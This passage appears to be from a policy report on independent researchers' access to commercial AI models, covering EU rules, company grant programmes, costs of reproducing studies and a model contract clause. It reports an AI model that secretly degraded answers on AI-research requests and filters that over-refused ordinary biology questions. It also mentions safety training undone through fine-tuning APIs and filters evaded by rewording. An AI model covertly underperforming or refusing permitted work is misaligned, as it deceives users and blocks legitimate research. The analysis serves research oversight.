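The first is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, has disclosed who funds the work, can keep the data secure and will publish the results free of charge. The regulator then orders the company to provide the data. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it doesn't have the data or because access would endanger security or trade secrets.

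This procedure solves a problem that NAIRR has not solved, because a regulator rather than the company decides who counts as independent. It is also mandatory for every service above the threshold. Companies that don't comply can be fined up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. In December 2025, the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million for several breaches, including failing to give researchers access to public data.

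Article 40 would not help a team re-run the newspaper study. It gives access to data for research on systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections. Even if a chatbot qualified as a very large search engine, its provider would have to hand over data about the service but would not have to keep an old model running. Article 40 does not cover a model that OpenAI sells to programmers through an API, because the model is neither a platform nor a search engine.

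Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, and Meta has refused. With some exceptions, signatories promise to have independent outside evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Testing teams should get enough time, for example 20 working days for most tests, and where appropriate they should see internal data such as the model's token scores. After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model.

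These terms go further than any that a research funder is known to have obtained. The AI Act also backs them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. Even a 1% chance of that fine would be an expected loss of $15 million, three times the large Schmidt Sciences grant in the table.

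But the code covers dangerous capabilities, so a political scientist studying newspapers has no claim to access under it. It also directs evaluators to the most capable version of a model on the market because it poses the greatest risk, while someone checking a published study usually needs an older version.

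## What researchers get from current access programmes

Most researchers have no legal right to use a commercial model, so they depend on what companies choose to offer. Companies give credits, which pay for API requests, or seats, which are accounts for a chat product such as ChatGPT. Credits are far more useful for re-running a study.

OpenAI has one programme that gives researchers credits and another that gives them seats. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, researchers can get up to $1,000 in credits to study the responsible use, risks and social effects of AI. The credits can be spent on any public OpenAI model and expire after 12 months. The seat programme, ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, began in July 2026 with 10,000 places. According to OpenAI's 16 November announcement, *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, up to 200,000 people can take part, and the company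 is giving out 50,000 new grants on a first-come, first-served basis. Each new grant covers a researcher and up to two collaborators, whereas participants at launch could invite four.

Anthropic expanded both kinds of support in August 2026. It opened 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientists, and its AI for Science programme now offers up to $50,000 in credits per project. A separate Anthropic programme gave free credits for safety research in 2025.

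Google's Gemini Academic Program gives academics API credits and lets them send more requests in a given time, but Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* does not state how large the credits are. Google Cloud also offers academics up to $5,000 for cloud computing, which a team could spend on running an open-weight model. Google also supports the Genesis Mission, a US government effort to speed up science with AI. In *Accelerating the frontiers of scientific discovery*, Google executives Kohli and Narain (2026) promised $40 million in tokens and cloud credits, including a year of Gemini for tens of thousands of people at national laboratories.

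Thinking Machines, the company that studied rounding errors, also offers *Safety Research Grants*, which give safety researchers access to models and support for up to six months.

| Programme | What researchers get | Duration | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 in API credits | 12 months | Researchers at universities, research organisations and non-profits |
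| OpenAI, ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Three ChatGPT Plus seats | Up to 12 months | Faculty and postdocs in seven fields |
| Anthropic, Claude Team plan for scientists | 1 to 25 seats at $0 or $15 a month each, plus some API credits | 12 months | Heads of academic and non-profit labs in science, mathematics, computing and engineering |
| Anthropic, AI for Science | Up to $50,000 in API credits per project | 6 months under earlier terms | Any researcher |
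| Google, Gemini Academic Program | API credits and higher limits | At Google's discretion | Academics |
| Thinking Machines, safety grants | Model access and support | Up to 6 months | Safety researchers |

None of these terms includes a promise to keep a particular model running, so a grant can outlast the model the team planned to use.

### Why a chat subscription does little for reproduction

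To re-run the newspaper study closely, a second team has to use the original snapshot and settings and save every request and answer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, the programme's help page, describes no way to fix a snapshot, set parameters or export logs. OpenAI also warns on that page that the models and features can differ from those in ordinary ChatGPT Plus. Users of Google's API, by contrast, can set top-k, which restricts each choice to the k most likely tokens, and top-p, which restricts it to the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen level.

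Saved chats would still let a sceptic compare the model's labels with the articles. But they would not include the hidden instructions, and OpenAI may remove a model from ChatGPT long before removing it from the API, as it did with GPT-4o.

Labelling thousands of articles in a chat window is also slow. If the team pasted in one article a minute, 10,000 articles would take 167 hours, a third of the time human coders would need. A coding agent could work through a folder of articles by itself, and OpenAI included one in the programme at launch, called Codex, a name it had used before. But the agent's own instructions and decisions could affect the labels.

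Anthropic's seats are more useful for reproduction because they come with API credits. The *Claude Team plan for scientists* lists monthly credits of $20 per standard seat and $100 per premium seat, up to $500 per lab. Five premium seats cost $75 a month and come with the full $500 in credits, so a lab could receive $6,000 in credits a year. Anthropic can withdraw the discount if a lab doesn't use the plan for 90 days.

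A chat seat suits studies of what voters see in ChatGPT, but an ordinary account is safer because the researcher workspace may behave differently.

### What $1,000 pays for

Suppose the newspaper team labels each of its 10,000 articles five times to average out the randomness. It sends 50,000 requests, each with 1,500 input tokens for the article and the instructions, and receives 500 output tokens of reasoning and labels. That makes 75 million input tokens and 25 million output tokens:

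cost = 75 × input price + 25 × output price

At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the study costs $375 + $625 = $1,000, which uses up the whole OpenAI grant.

OpenAI's current prices for GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Astra are far from the price in that example, one below it and the other above. The table assumes that output costs five times as much as input, as in the example.

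| Model | Input price | Cost of the study | Cost with 5,000 output tokens per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $20 | $132.50 |
| Illustrative model | $5 | $1,000 | $6,625 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $2,000 | $13,250 |

The grant would pay for the study 50 times over with Luna, but for only half of it with Astra, or less than a tenth if Astra reasoned at length.

Even a team with $980 in credits left over can't pass them on to a critic, because OpenAI does not transfer credits to another account or institution, including when the researcher who won them changes university. The credits also expire. If the newspaper team had received its grant on 15 October 2025, the day it labelled the articles, its credits would have expired a month after the paper appeared.

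A second team could apply for its own grant, but OpenAI reviews applications only in March, June, September and December and issues credits about four to six weeks after each review. If the team applied on publication day, 15 September 2026, and OpenAI finished that month's review on 30 September, the credits would arrive between 28 October and 11 November. The team would then have at most 44 days before the model's shutdown on 11 December. If it missed the September review, the credits would arrive after the shutdown. The team would do better to pay for a $20 study itself.

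### Who gets in, and why companies choose

The newspaper team probably couldn't get seats from OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI's seven eligible fields are biology, chemistry and materials, computer science, earth and planetary sciences, engineering, mathematics and physics, and the lead researcher must have published in one of them within the past three years. Anthropic's list is similar but adds "related fields".

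OpenAI's credit programme has no such list of disciplines, but it favours research about AI, in areas such as fairness, misuse and the effects of AI on society. A study of whether ChatGPT leans left fits well, unlike a study of newspapers that merely uses a model. OpenAI also welcomes suggestions outside the areas it names.

Researchers who want to repeat someone else's study may find it even harder to get access. Anthropic judges applications to AI for Science partly by their contribution to foundational research and by how valuable its model would be for the project. A team that suspects that the model mislabels articles would struggle to meet the second criterion. Thinking Machines does consider how easily others can reproduce a proposed method, but that favours new methods and doesn't necessarily help someone who wants to check an old result.

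Eligibility also depends on affiliation and country. OpenAI's credit programme requires an affiliation with a university, research organisation or non-profit, so a freelance journalist can't apply alone. OpenAI and Google accept applicants only from supported countries. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches "AI for Science" grant program* reports that Anthropic excluded applicants from countries including China, Russia and Iran. Some researchers in unsupported countries may turn to the unofficial resellers that Zhang and colleagues studied and risk getting a different model from the one they paid for.

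Free access opens research to people who couldn't otherwise afford it, and OpenAI says its credits are especially meant for researchers with little money. But its seat programme began at selected universities with a high level of research activity, which probably had the most money already. Even so, by 10 August 2026, OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) had drawn more than 13,000 applications for up to 65,000 seats, and the company decided to allot the first 10,000 by lottery.

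The companies have good reasons to check applicants. OpenAI verifies people and institutions to prevent fraud, which is a real risk because resellers can turn free credits into cash. Anthropic screens AI for Science projects for research that could help someone make a biological weapon. A company that gives away $50,000 can also reasonably ask whether the project is likely to work, as any funder would. Rejected researchers can still buy credits if they are in a supported country.

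Not all of these reasons justify choosing projects by topic. OpenAI limited the cost by using a lottery, without judging which eligible projects deserved a seat, and identity checks can catch fraud whatever the research question. Choosing by topic is most problematic for expensive studies of the sponsor's own models, because a team that can't pay $13,250 needs the approval of the company it wants to test.

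The application process used to be a larger obstacle. When GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current, a policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, criticised companies for unresponsive access programmes. Researchers had to wait for approval or risk losing their accounts for breaking company rules. OpenAI now publishes the months in which it reviews applications, and Anthropic and Google review them monthly. But Anthropic doesn't reply individually to applicants rejected from its AI for Science programme. Neither that programme nor OpenAI's credit programme exempts researchers from the usage rules, so a grantee who deliberately tries to make a model misbehave can still lose their account.

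### When safeguards block research

Researchers with money and an account may still find that a model won't do their work. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters for biology and cybersecurity that openly passed some requests to a weaker model. The company also deliberately made Fable's answers worse on requests about developing advanced AI, without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company had disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page safety document.

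Anthropic estimated that the hidden limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but that is an average over all customers. A researcher who studies how to train language models could have run into it constantly. A hidden limit also makes measurements unreliable. If Fable had solved 40% of a set of training problems, nobody outside Anthropic could have told whether the limit had lowered the score. Researchers can at least count and report open refusals.

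Anthropic defended the limit as a way to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own AI research and increase its lead. Both could be right, because a limit that slows reckless developers also slows everyone else outside Anthropic.

Anthropic soon apologised and promised to make the limit visible. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, when a user asked for help with training advanced models, Fable would now openly pass the request to Claude Opus 4.8.

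The biology filter blocked ordinary academic questions. In a June test by the personal site seconds0, Fable 5's filters blocked 43 of 120 academic questions, including every question in high-school biology and 11 of 15 in virology, but none in computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. This was a small test by one person, but the contrast is too large to be chance.

Anthropic said in August that it had started with a very broad filter because the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. It had since rewritten the filter's rules to allow more harmless uses, so anyone who repeats the June test now would probably get fewer refusals, even with the same model weights. Professional biologists gained less from the change, because Anthropic still blocked their queries and drug-development work on Fable while it set up a separate access programme with the US government.

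In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Lambert, who develops open models, says the secrecy damaged trust more than the restriction on AI research, which Lambert had expected eventually. Lambert proposes that Anthropic let academics and non-profit researchers use its models without these safeguards. Such a programme would have to verify who its users are, as the companies already do for their free seats. It would be riskier than free seats, though, because anyone who stole an account would get an unfiltered model.

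### The gap between company staff and outsiders

*Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, argues that outside safety researchers should get models as good as those a company's own staff use. Outsiders can fall behind because a company doesn't release its best model or releases it late. They may also face stricter safeguards, high prices or a ban on fine-tuning.

The author thinks that delays in access will matter more as AI speeds up research, and illustrates this with a forecast by the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI progress. In the forecast for June 2028, the best internal model makes software research 2.8 times as fast, while a model three months older makes it perhaps twice as fast. By February 2029, the figures are 84 and 9. A three-month delay would therefore put outsiders behind by a factor of 1.4 in June 2028 and more than 9 in February 2029.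 The author warns that these numbers probably overstate the gap, since AI is likely to speed up outsiders' work less than it speeds up software research.

Several commenters complained that refusals were blocking their work, which the author hadn't seen outside safety researchers do. One from Forethought, a research group, reported that Fable blocked their work "reasonably often" in about five days of use, even when they were only reviewing documents and thinking through strategy. A commenter from METR, which evaluates advanced models, wrote that permanent Fable safeguards would seriously hamper its measurements of how well AI does AI research. Another reported that Apollo, which also tests models, had no exemption from the AI-research filter. These accounts come from people who work close to the restricted subjects and don't include a refusal rate, but they show that the filters affected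 legitimate work.

A commenter on the post also distinguished using a model to speed up research from studying the model itself. Outsiders who study a model need tools such as fine-tuning and a view of its internal workings more than they need the newest release. Reproducing a published study often requires an old model, and according to the post, companies have been reluctant to give outsiders deprecated ones.

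### Whether sponsored access changes findings

No published study appears to have measured whether free access makes researchers' findings more favourable to the company providing it. If grantees' papers were more favourable to OpenAI's models than papers by paying users, it would be hard to tell whether the grantees had softened their conclusions or OpenAI had picked friendlier projects. Researchers who want more credits from OpenAI must submit a new application, in which they can describe their progress, so they have a mild reason not to annoy the company.

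The forum discussion offers some evidence that depending on the companies can affect what people disclose about their access, though it doesn't show that METR changed a finding. One participant thought METR had good reason to keep quiet about any special access, since outsiders relied on the companies' goodwill and publicity would bring the companies more requests. Another was baffled that safety groups would make the companies' arguments for them. The METR commenter wrote that the group was not very adversarial towards companies from day to day but kept editorial control of its work.

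A written agreement can limit a sponsor's influence. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a pilot with METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford. The groups chose the questions. Claude read about 250,000 user conversations for each group, and the researchers received only summaries and counts. Under the agreement, Anthropic could review their write-ups for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and advice on misuse, but could not block an inconvenient conclusion.

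Anthropic still controlled much of the pilot. It picked groups it already knew and trusted, and it had the final say over which data to share. It edited or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the summaries, and dropped one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that a badly worded prompt had produced misleading results. It published the outputs the groups received, so other researchers can repeat the later analysis, but they can't check how Claude summarised the conversations because the originals stay with Anthropic.

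Free access can also make researchers the subjects of a company's study. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists in OpenAI's seat programme. In its survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Liao, Shan and Chatterji all worked for OpenAI, and the scientists had signed up for free ChatGPT, so the figure is a poor guide to what scientists in general expect.

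Dependence on one supplier is easier to predict than bias. Under Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026), a lab pays the current price after its first 12 months unless it cancels, and by then it may have built its programs and prompts around Claude. Credits also cover only the sponsor's models. A newspaper team with OpenAI credits could repeat its labelling on a second OpenAI model for free but would have to pay to try Claude or Gemini. That discourages testing on another company's model, which is more informative because two models from the same company are more likely to make the same mistakes.

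## What the access terms would have to say, and what each would cost the provider

A company could satisfy a vague demand for "research access" by giving researchers free chat accounts, so whoever imposes the condition must specify what the provider has to keep running, for whom and at what price. No term can guarantee identical answers, because rounding can vary with server load and change the output even at a temperature of zero.

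| Term | Failure it would cure | Main cost or risk for the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed snapshots with a minimum lifetime | The model changes or retires soon after publication | Computing capacity |
| Retired models on request | Nobody can run an old study's model | Capacity, upkeep of old software, misuse |
| Access for people who check a study | The original team can re-run it but its critics can't | Checking who they are |
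| Disclosure of hidden instructions and filters | Nobody can tell why a result changed | Trade secrets, help for attackers |
| Token probabilities and fine-tuning | Some studies are impossible or very expensive to repeat | Copying of the model, loss of safeguards |
| Stable research prices | A second team can't afford the re-run | Lost revenue, resale of credits |
| Protection from suspension and lawsuits | Researchers lose access or avoid sensitive tests | Malicious users who pose as researchers |
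| No veto over publication | Unwelcome results disappear | Leaks of confidential information |
| Independent selection of applicants | The company picks friendly researchers | Less control over who gets in |

### What researchers have asked for

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, sorted the ways of working with a model into five groups. Researchers can sample from a model by sending it prompts and collecting the answers, fine-tune it, inspect the numbers inside it, or modify those numbers while it runs. The fifth group covers background material such as training data and related models of other sizes.

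Bucknall and Trager recorded the forms of access used in 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. Seven of the 12, all based mainly at universities, said that a lack of access often determined which projects they could pursue. Company researchers used only models they could reach internally in 26 of their 37 papers, while academics did so in one of 18. The papers date from April 2023 or earlier, so the proportions may have changed, but the five groups are still useful for drafting terms.

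The newspaper study needs only sampling, from a version that stays the same. A study of why a chatbot leans left might also need fine-tuning or details of the training. A funder shouldn't demand all five forms of access for every study, because the risk to the provider grows quickly with more access. According to Bucknall and Trager, someone who can see enough of a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes, can approximate its weights. Their recommended research API excludes inspection and modification but includes stable versions that stay available after newer models appear.

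### A minimum lifetime for each snapshot

*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a review of six companies carried out with support from the Mozilla Foundation, found that most offered neither sufficiently clear version names nor stable versions. OpenAI and Anthropic now normally offer fixed snapshots, so researchers mainly need more time before those snapshots are withdrawn. If OpenAI had to serve every snapshot for two years after release, readers of the newspaper study would have 326 days to re-run it instead of 87. A three-year minimum would give them 692 days.

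The access period should start when the company releases the model, so that the company can plan for the end date. If it started when a paper came out, each new paper would renew the obligation, and the company might never be able to retire a popular model.

The longer each model must stay available, the more models a company has to serve at once. A company that releases four models a year and keeps each for one year has four to serve, but with a three-year minimum it has twelve. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in line with their number.

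The term also has to define "fixed". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists problems that outside evaluators have run into, including updates in the middle of a test and overloaded providers that switch to weaker or quantized models without saying so. A fixed snapshot should therefore keep the same weights, number format and default reasoning settings. The provider then couldn't save money by substituting a compressed copy, but as a compromise it could offer that copy under a different name.

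### What it costs to keep a retired model

A retired model costs money even when nobody uses it, if the provider keeps it ready to answer. Its weights have to sit in the memory of GPUs, the chips that run AI models. Suppose a model needs eight GPUs that each rent for $3 an hour. There are 8,760 hours in a year and 672 in four weeks:

always on: 8 × $3 × 8,760 = $210,240 a year

one week each quarter: 8 × $3 × 672 = $16,128 a year

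The second arrangement costs 92% less, and a second team waits at most about twelve weeks for the next opening.

Larger models cost more because they need more memory. The table assumes that each weight takes up two bytes, that each GPU holds 80 gigabytes and that GPUs come in groups of eight. The model sizes are illustrative, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their leading models.

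| Number of weights | Memory for the weights | GPUs | Always on, per year | One week each quarter, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion | 400 GB | 8 | $210,000 | $16,000 |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 32 | $841,000 | $65,000 |
| 3 trillion | 6,000 GB | 80 | $2.1 million | $161,000 |

Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, but all the weights still have to be in memory. The provider could halve the memory by storing each weight in one byte, but researchers would then be testing a quantized copy instead of the original.

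The cost per study depends on how many teams share the week. If the eight GPUs generate 2,000 tokens a second in total, the newspaper study's five runs, with 25 million output tokens, take about three and a half hours. One week would fit 48 such studies at $84 each. If only one team used the week, it would still need all eight GPUs, so its study would cost about $4,000. The provider can avoid some of this waste by loading a model only in quarters when somebody asks for it.

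Maintaining the software that old models run on may cost more than the GPUs. In the comments on a post by thezvi, one reader suggested restarting old models from time to time, and others disagreed about whether this would save much. One expected the computing cost to be negligible but thought that reinstalling everything a model depends on might not be easy. If ten small models needed one engineer at $300,000 a year, the engineer would cost nearly twice as much as the GPUs for all ten.

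Providers can also object that rental prices understate the cost when chips are scarce. If a company could earn $10 an hour from each GPU by serving its newest model, giving up eight of them for four weeks would cost it about $54,000 in income. thezvi accepts that the cost is real and that keeping every model available by the usual methods isn't practical for now. But a funder can choose only the models that many published studies used, pay the market price and schedule the weeks for when demand is low. A cloud company that already hosts the provider's models could also run them instead.

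The risk of misuse is harder to resolve with money. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) warn in *Position Paper* that people might use old models with weak safeguards to break the safeguards of newer ones. A provider could put a modern filter in front of the old model, but the filter might block articles that the original study had labelled. It would be better to let approved researchers use the old model with its original filters and to log their requests. Anthropic already offers Claude Opus 3 in the API by request, so a company can restrict a retired model to applicants without shutting it off.

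### Access for the people who check a study

Keeping a model available for years does little to help critics if the provider closes it to new customers early, as OpenAI has done with some models. A funder can prevent this by tying access to the study. The original team would register the model, the access route and the number of tokens it used. Anyone approved to check the study could then use up to, say, three times as many tokens. At GPT-6 Luna's prices, with output at five times the input price, each person checking the newspaper study would cost the provider at most $60.

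The provider has to check applicants' identities, since a criminal could pose as a researcher. But a small usage allowance is worth little to a thief, and the reviewer can compare the request with the published paper. A full scientific review of the applicant's plan would be excessive for a re-run of an existing study.

The second team should normally use the same public API as the original team. Harrington and Vermeulen warn that a company might serve a slightly different model through a special API for researchers, which would defeat the purpose. Bucknall and Trager see a case for a separate service when researchers need closer access and the provider needs stronger security, but that hardly applies to a team that only sends articles and stores labels.

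Providers object to research access on privacy grounds, and the objection is strong when researchers want to see how customers use a chatbot. Harrington and Vermeulen point out that people may put personal or commercially sensitive information into their questions and expect it to stay private. Re-running the newspaper study requires no customer conversations, but the provider receives the researchers' texts, so the researchers have more reason to worry about privacy than the provider does. The agreement should forbid the provider from training on those texts or sharing them with anyone except the staff who investigate misuse.

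### Hidden instructions and filters

Harrington and Vermeulen describe image generators from OpenAI and Google that added words to users' requests to make pictures of people more diverse. A researcher who used them to measure a model's bias would also have measured the effect of the added words.

Researchers can also be misled when they don't know how a model was trained. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback. Credible sources later told the author that the model had never had such training, so the explanation did not apply.

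The provider would fix the first problem by keeping a dated record of its hidden instructions, filters, default settings and serving software. The record should cost little, since a company needs something like it to find faults in its own service. Publishing all of it is riskier, because an attacker who knows exactly what triggers a filter can reword a request to get past it, and a rival can learn from a well-written instruction. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that companies could share filter thresholds, but only in an experimental arrangement that goes beyond current practice.

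A dated list of changes would be enough for most re-runs. If the second team gets fewer hostile labels and the list includes a new filter in March, the team can count refusals before and after that date. The provider could also publish a hash, a short code computed from the text, for each hidden instruction. Changing a single word changes the hash, but nobody can easily recover a long text from it. An independent reviewer could hold the full instructions under a confidentiality agreement and tell researchers whether a change is likely to matter.

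### Token probabilities and fine-tuning

Access to token probabilities can replace hundreds of requests. Suppose the model has a 66.5% chance of labelling one ambiguous article "hostile". A team that sees only the labels and wants to estimate that chance to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, needs this many runs:

n = 1.96² × 0.665 × 0.335 / 0.05² ≈ 342

If the API returns the probability, one request is enough. The gain is smaller for a model that reasons before answering. The probability then depends on the reasoning in each run, so the team still needs several runs.

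Access to token probabilities has become rarer. Harrington and Vermeulen reported in 2024 that OpenAI gave researchers probabilities for the five most likely tokens, but the company now returns none for GPT-6 Astra.

Providers have good reason to be cautious. Bucknall and Trager note that developers can cheaply improve a weak model by training it on a stronger model's answers. Harrington and Vermeulen cite research that used token probabilities to work out the top layer of a closed model, although not the layers below it. A company that sells its model's text to the public already runs the first risk, and giving researchers the same text adds little to it. A copier can learn more from token probabilities, but a provider could reduce that risk by returning them only for the labels the study allows, rounded to whole percentages.

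Some studies require fine-tuning. One researcher told Bucknall and Trager that a project about how models respond to fine-tuning would be impossible without a practical way to fine-tune them. But fine-tuning can also undo a model's safety training. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which researchers did this through companies' own APIs without being detected.

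A provider could keep the original team's fine-tuned model and let another team query it. That team could then check the study's answers even if the provider no longer accepted training jobs, but not whether the training itself would work again. To let them check that too, the provider could rerun the training once on the original file, after repeating the original safety checks.

Researchers who need to look inside a model could work on a secure computer at the company. Alternatively, as Shevlane suggested, they could test their analysis on a mock version of the system, and the company could then run it on the real one. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, external evaluators had not yet tried such internal access on closed models. A funder could pay for a trial, but it shouldn't make internal access a standard term yet.

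### Prices and rate limits

Checking a model can be too expensive even when the model is available. A doctoral student told Bucknall and Trager that experiments through an API get costly when researchers want statistically significant results. While the model is in normal service, the agreement could cap the price at what the original team paid.

The cost to the provider depends on the model. Suppose 200 people a year each check a study as large as the newspaper study, using three times as many tokens as the original. At list prices, their use would cost $12,000 with GPT-6 Luna and $1.2 million with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's own expense would be lower, because list prices presumably include a profit. But no company would want to give away that much use of Astra without limiting the number of researchers. The provider could instead charge researchers only what the computing costs, and the funder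 could pay the bill.

The price term must also guarantee a minimum request rate. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists very low rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer can send in a given time, among the obstacles for evaluators. The newspaper study needs 50,000 requests, so a team with a one-week window would have to send about five a minute without a break. At one a minute, it would finish only the first of its five runs through the 10,000 articles before the model went offline.

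Low prices attract resellers as well as researchers. Tying the allowance to a registered study and the named people checking it discourages resale without requiring the provider to judge their research.

### Suspended accounts and lawsuits

Researchers who test a model's safeguards often have to ask it for things that ordinary users aren't allowed to request, so they can look like attackers to the company. Longpre and colleagues reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts used for public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was testing whether its image generator copied existing works. It gave no refunds, and the artist quickly lost hundreds of dollars.

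Longpre and colleagues proposed two safe harbours, which are promises not to punish researchers who follow published rules. The legal one would commit a company not to sue them for good-faith research. The technical one would commit it to make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, to offer an appeal and to restore access after a mistake. Researchers would have to protect private data, avoid damaging the service and report security flaws promptly. If the rules required it, they would also keep those flaws secret, usually for 90 days.

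The legal danger for someone who re-runs a newspaper study is probably small. US anti-hacking law mainly targets people who enter computer systems without permission, and the Supreme Court narrowed it in 2021. Harrington and Vermeulen think a researcher who gets forbidden output through an ordinary account has arguably broken only the terms of service. They add that the law is unclear, which can be enough to discourage a doctoral student without a lawyer. A company's promise can't protect anyone from criminal prosecution.

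Some of this has changed since 2024. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal. Signatories to the EU's code of practice promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who follow certain rules. These promises don't cover the newspaper team, whose study has nothing to do with AI safety but whose articles about terrorist attacks might trigger an automatic suspension.

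Criminals could also claim this protection by calling themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection depends on conduct, which a company can judge afterwards, so anyone who causes harm loses it. But a company may not want to wait if someone asks for help with a biological weapon. Researchers could register their plans in advance, so that staff can compare a suspicious request with the plan before closing the account. Companies have relaxed their rules in a controlled setting before. At the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023, Anthropic, Google, Cohere and OpenAI supplied models through special APIs that did not ban people for forbidden prompts, and participants worked on secure laptops.

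Fast appeals matter a lot for models that are close to retirement. A team that loses its account for three weeks in the last month before a model is retired may never finish its study, so the agreement should require the provider to give back the lost time.

### No veto over publication

If a provider can block results, the published record makes its models look more reliable than they are. Suppose 40 teams re-run studies and ten get a different result. If the provider blocks five of those ten, readers see five failures in 35 attempts, or 14%, when the true figure is 25%.

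The question became urgent in autumn 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI invited outside evaluators to work inside the companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, reports that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, while OpenAI defended cuts that protected confidential information.

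The companies feared that evaluators could pass secrets to a rival. The fear is reasonable, because someone who works inside a company for weeks may learn how it trains its models. Reuters adds that the facts a company wants to protect can be the same ones readers need to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments over redactions.

A team that re-runs a study through the API sees only its own prompts, the model's answers and whatever the provider has disclosed under the agreement. The provider could therefore get a short period, perhaps 30 days, to point out personal data, unfixed security flaws and confidential information that it supplied. An independent reviewer would settle disagreements. The provider could publish a reply, but it could not block a paper over an embarrassing result or a method it disliked.

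### Who selects the applicants

Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that knowing someone at OpenAI seemed to help applicants get into its programmes. This was only an impression, but a company that selects the researchers who evaluate it will have trouble disproving it. Longpre and colleagues suggest giving universities and non-profits their own API keys. Each organisation would approve researchers and answer for any misuse. The University of Michigan had already acted as an intermediary for researchers who wanted data from Meta's social networks.

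The body that reviews access applications needs the power to decide them. Harrington and Vermeulen describe an earlier proposal for a review board that would assess applications but let the developer make the final decision. They also suggest that a legal duty to provide access may be necessary, because some companies had been slow to give the UK's AI Safety Institute access before release. Even a legal duty can have gaps. The EU code requires independent external evaluators, but *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes an exemption for companies that can't appoint a suitably qualified one, which leaves room to argue about who is qualified.

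The independence of both government bodies and private evaluators is open to doubt. *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) reports that the White House had officials at a nominally independent AI centre in the US Commerce Department report to it informally. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some private evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. A funder could reduce the risk of bias by publishing reviewers' decisions and naming several reviewers in different countries, so that an applicant rejected by one could try another.

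The provider gives up some control but should keep the right to object to an applicant for legal or security reasons, or because the applicant gave a false identity. Administration would not cost much. If a reviewer spent five hours on each of 100 applications a year at $100 an hour, the total would be $50,000, which the funder could pay.

### Export controls

A contract can't oblige a company to break the law, and a government order can cut off a model without notice, as happened to two Anthropic models in June 2026. The agreement could still limit the damage by requiring the provider to exclude only the people the order covers, if it can identify them, and to add the lost days to the end of the access period.

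To identify them, the provider may have to check researchers' nationality, which costs money and intrudes on their privacy. An independent reviewer could check once and tell the provider only whether a person is eligible. If the order allowed it, an eligible team could also run the experiment for an excluded one and publish the answers. A funder that supports international projects should settle this before the work starts.

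### A model clause

This wording is illustrative and does not come from an existing agreement. The numbers are starting points for negotiation. "Checker" means a person the independent Reviewer has approved to re-run or test a published study that used the Model.

1. The Provider will serve the Model with the same weights, number format and default settings for at least 24 months after its release.
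2. For three years after retirement, the Provider will load the Model for one week in any quarter for which a Checker requests it 30 days ahead. The Funder will pay the hosting cost, up to $20,000 a year.
3. The Provider may object to a Checker within ten working days, but only on grounds of law, a specific security risk or false identity. The Reviewer will decide disputes, except where the law forbids access.
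4. Checkers will have the access route, settings and functions that the original study used, and up to three times as many tokens. Until the Model retires, they will pay no more per token than the original team did.
5. The Provider will publish the date of each change to its hidden instructions, filters and serving software, and will give the Reviewer the full text of the instructions in confidence.
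6. The Provider will not suspend or sue a Checker for good-faith research that follows its published safety rules. It will answer appeals within five working days and give back any time lost through a mistaken suspension.
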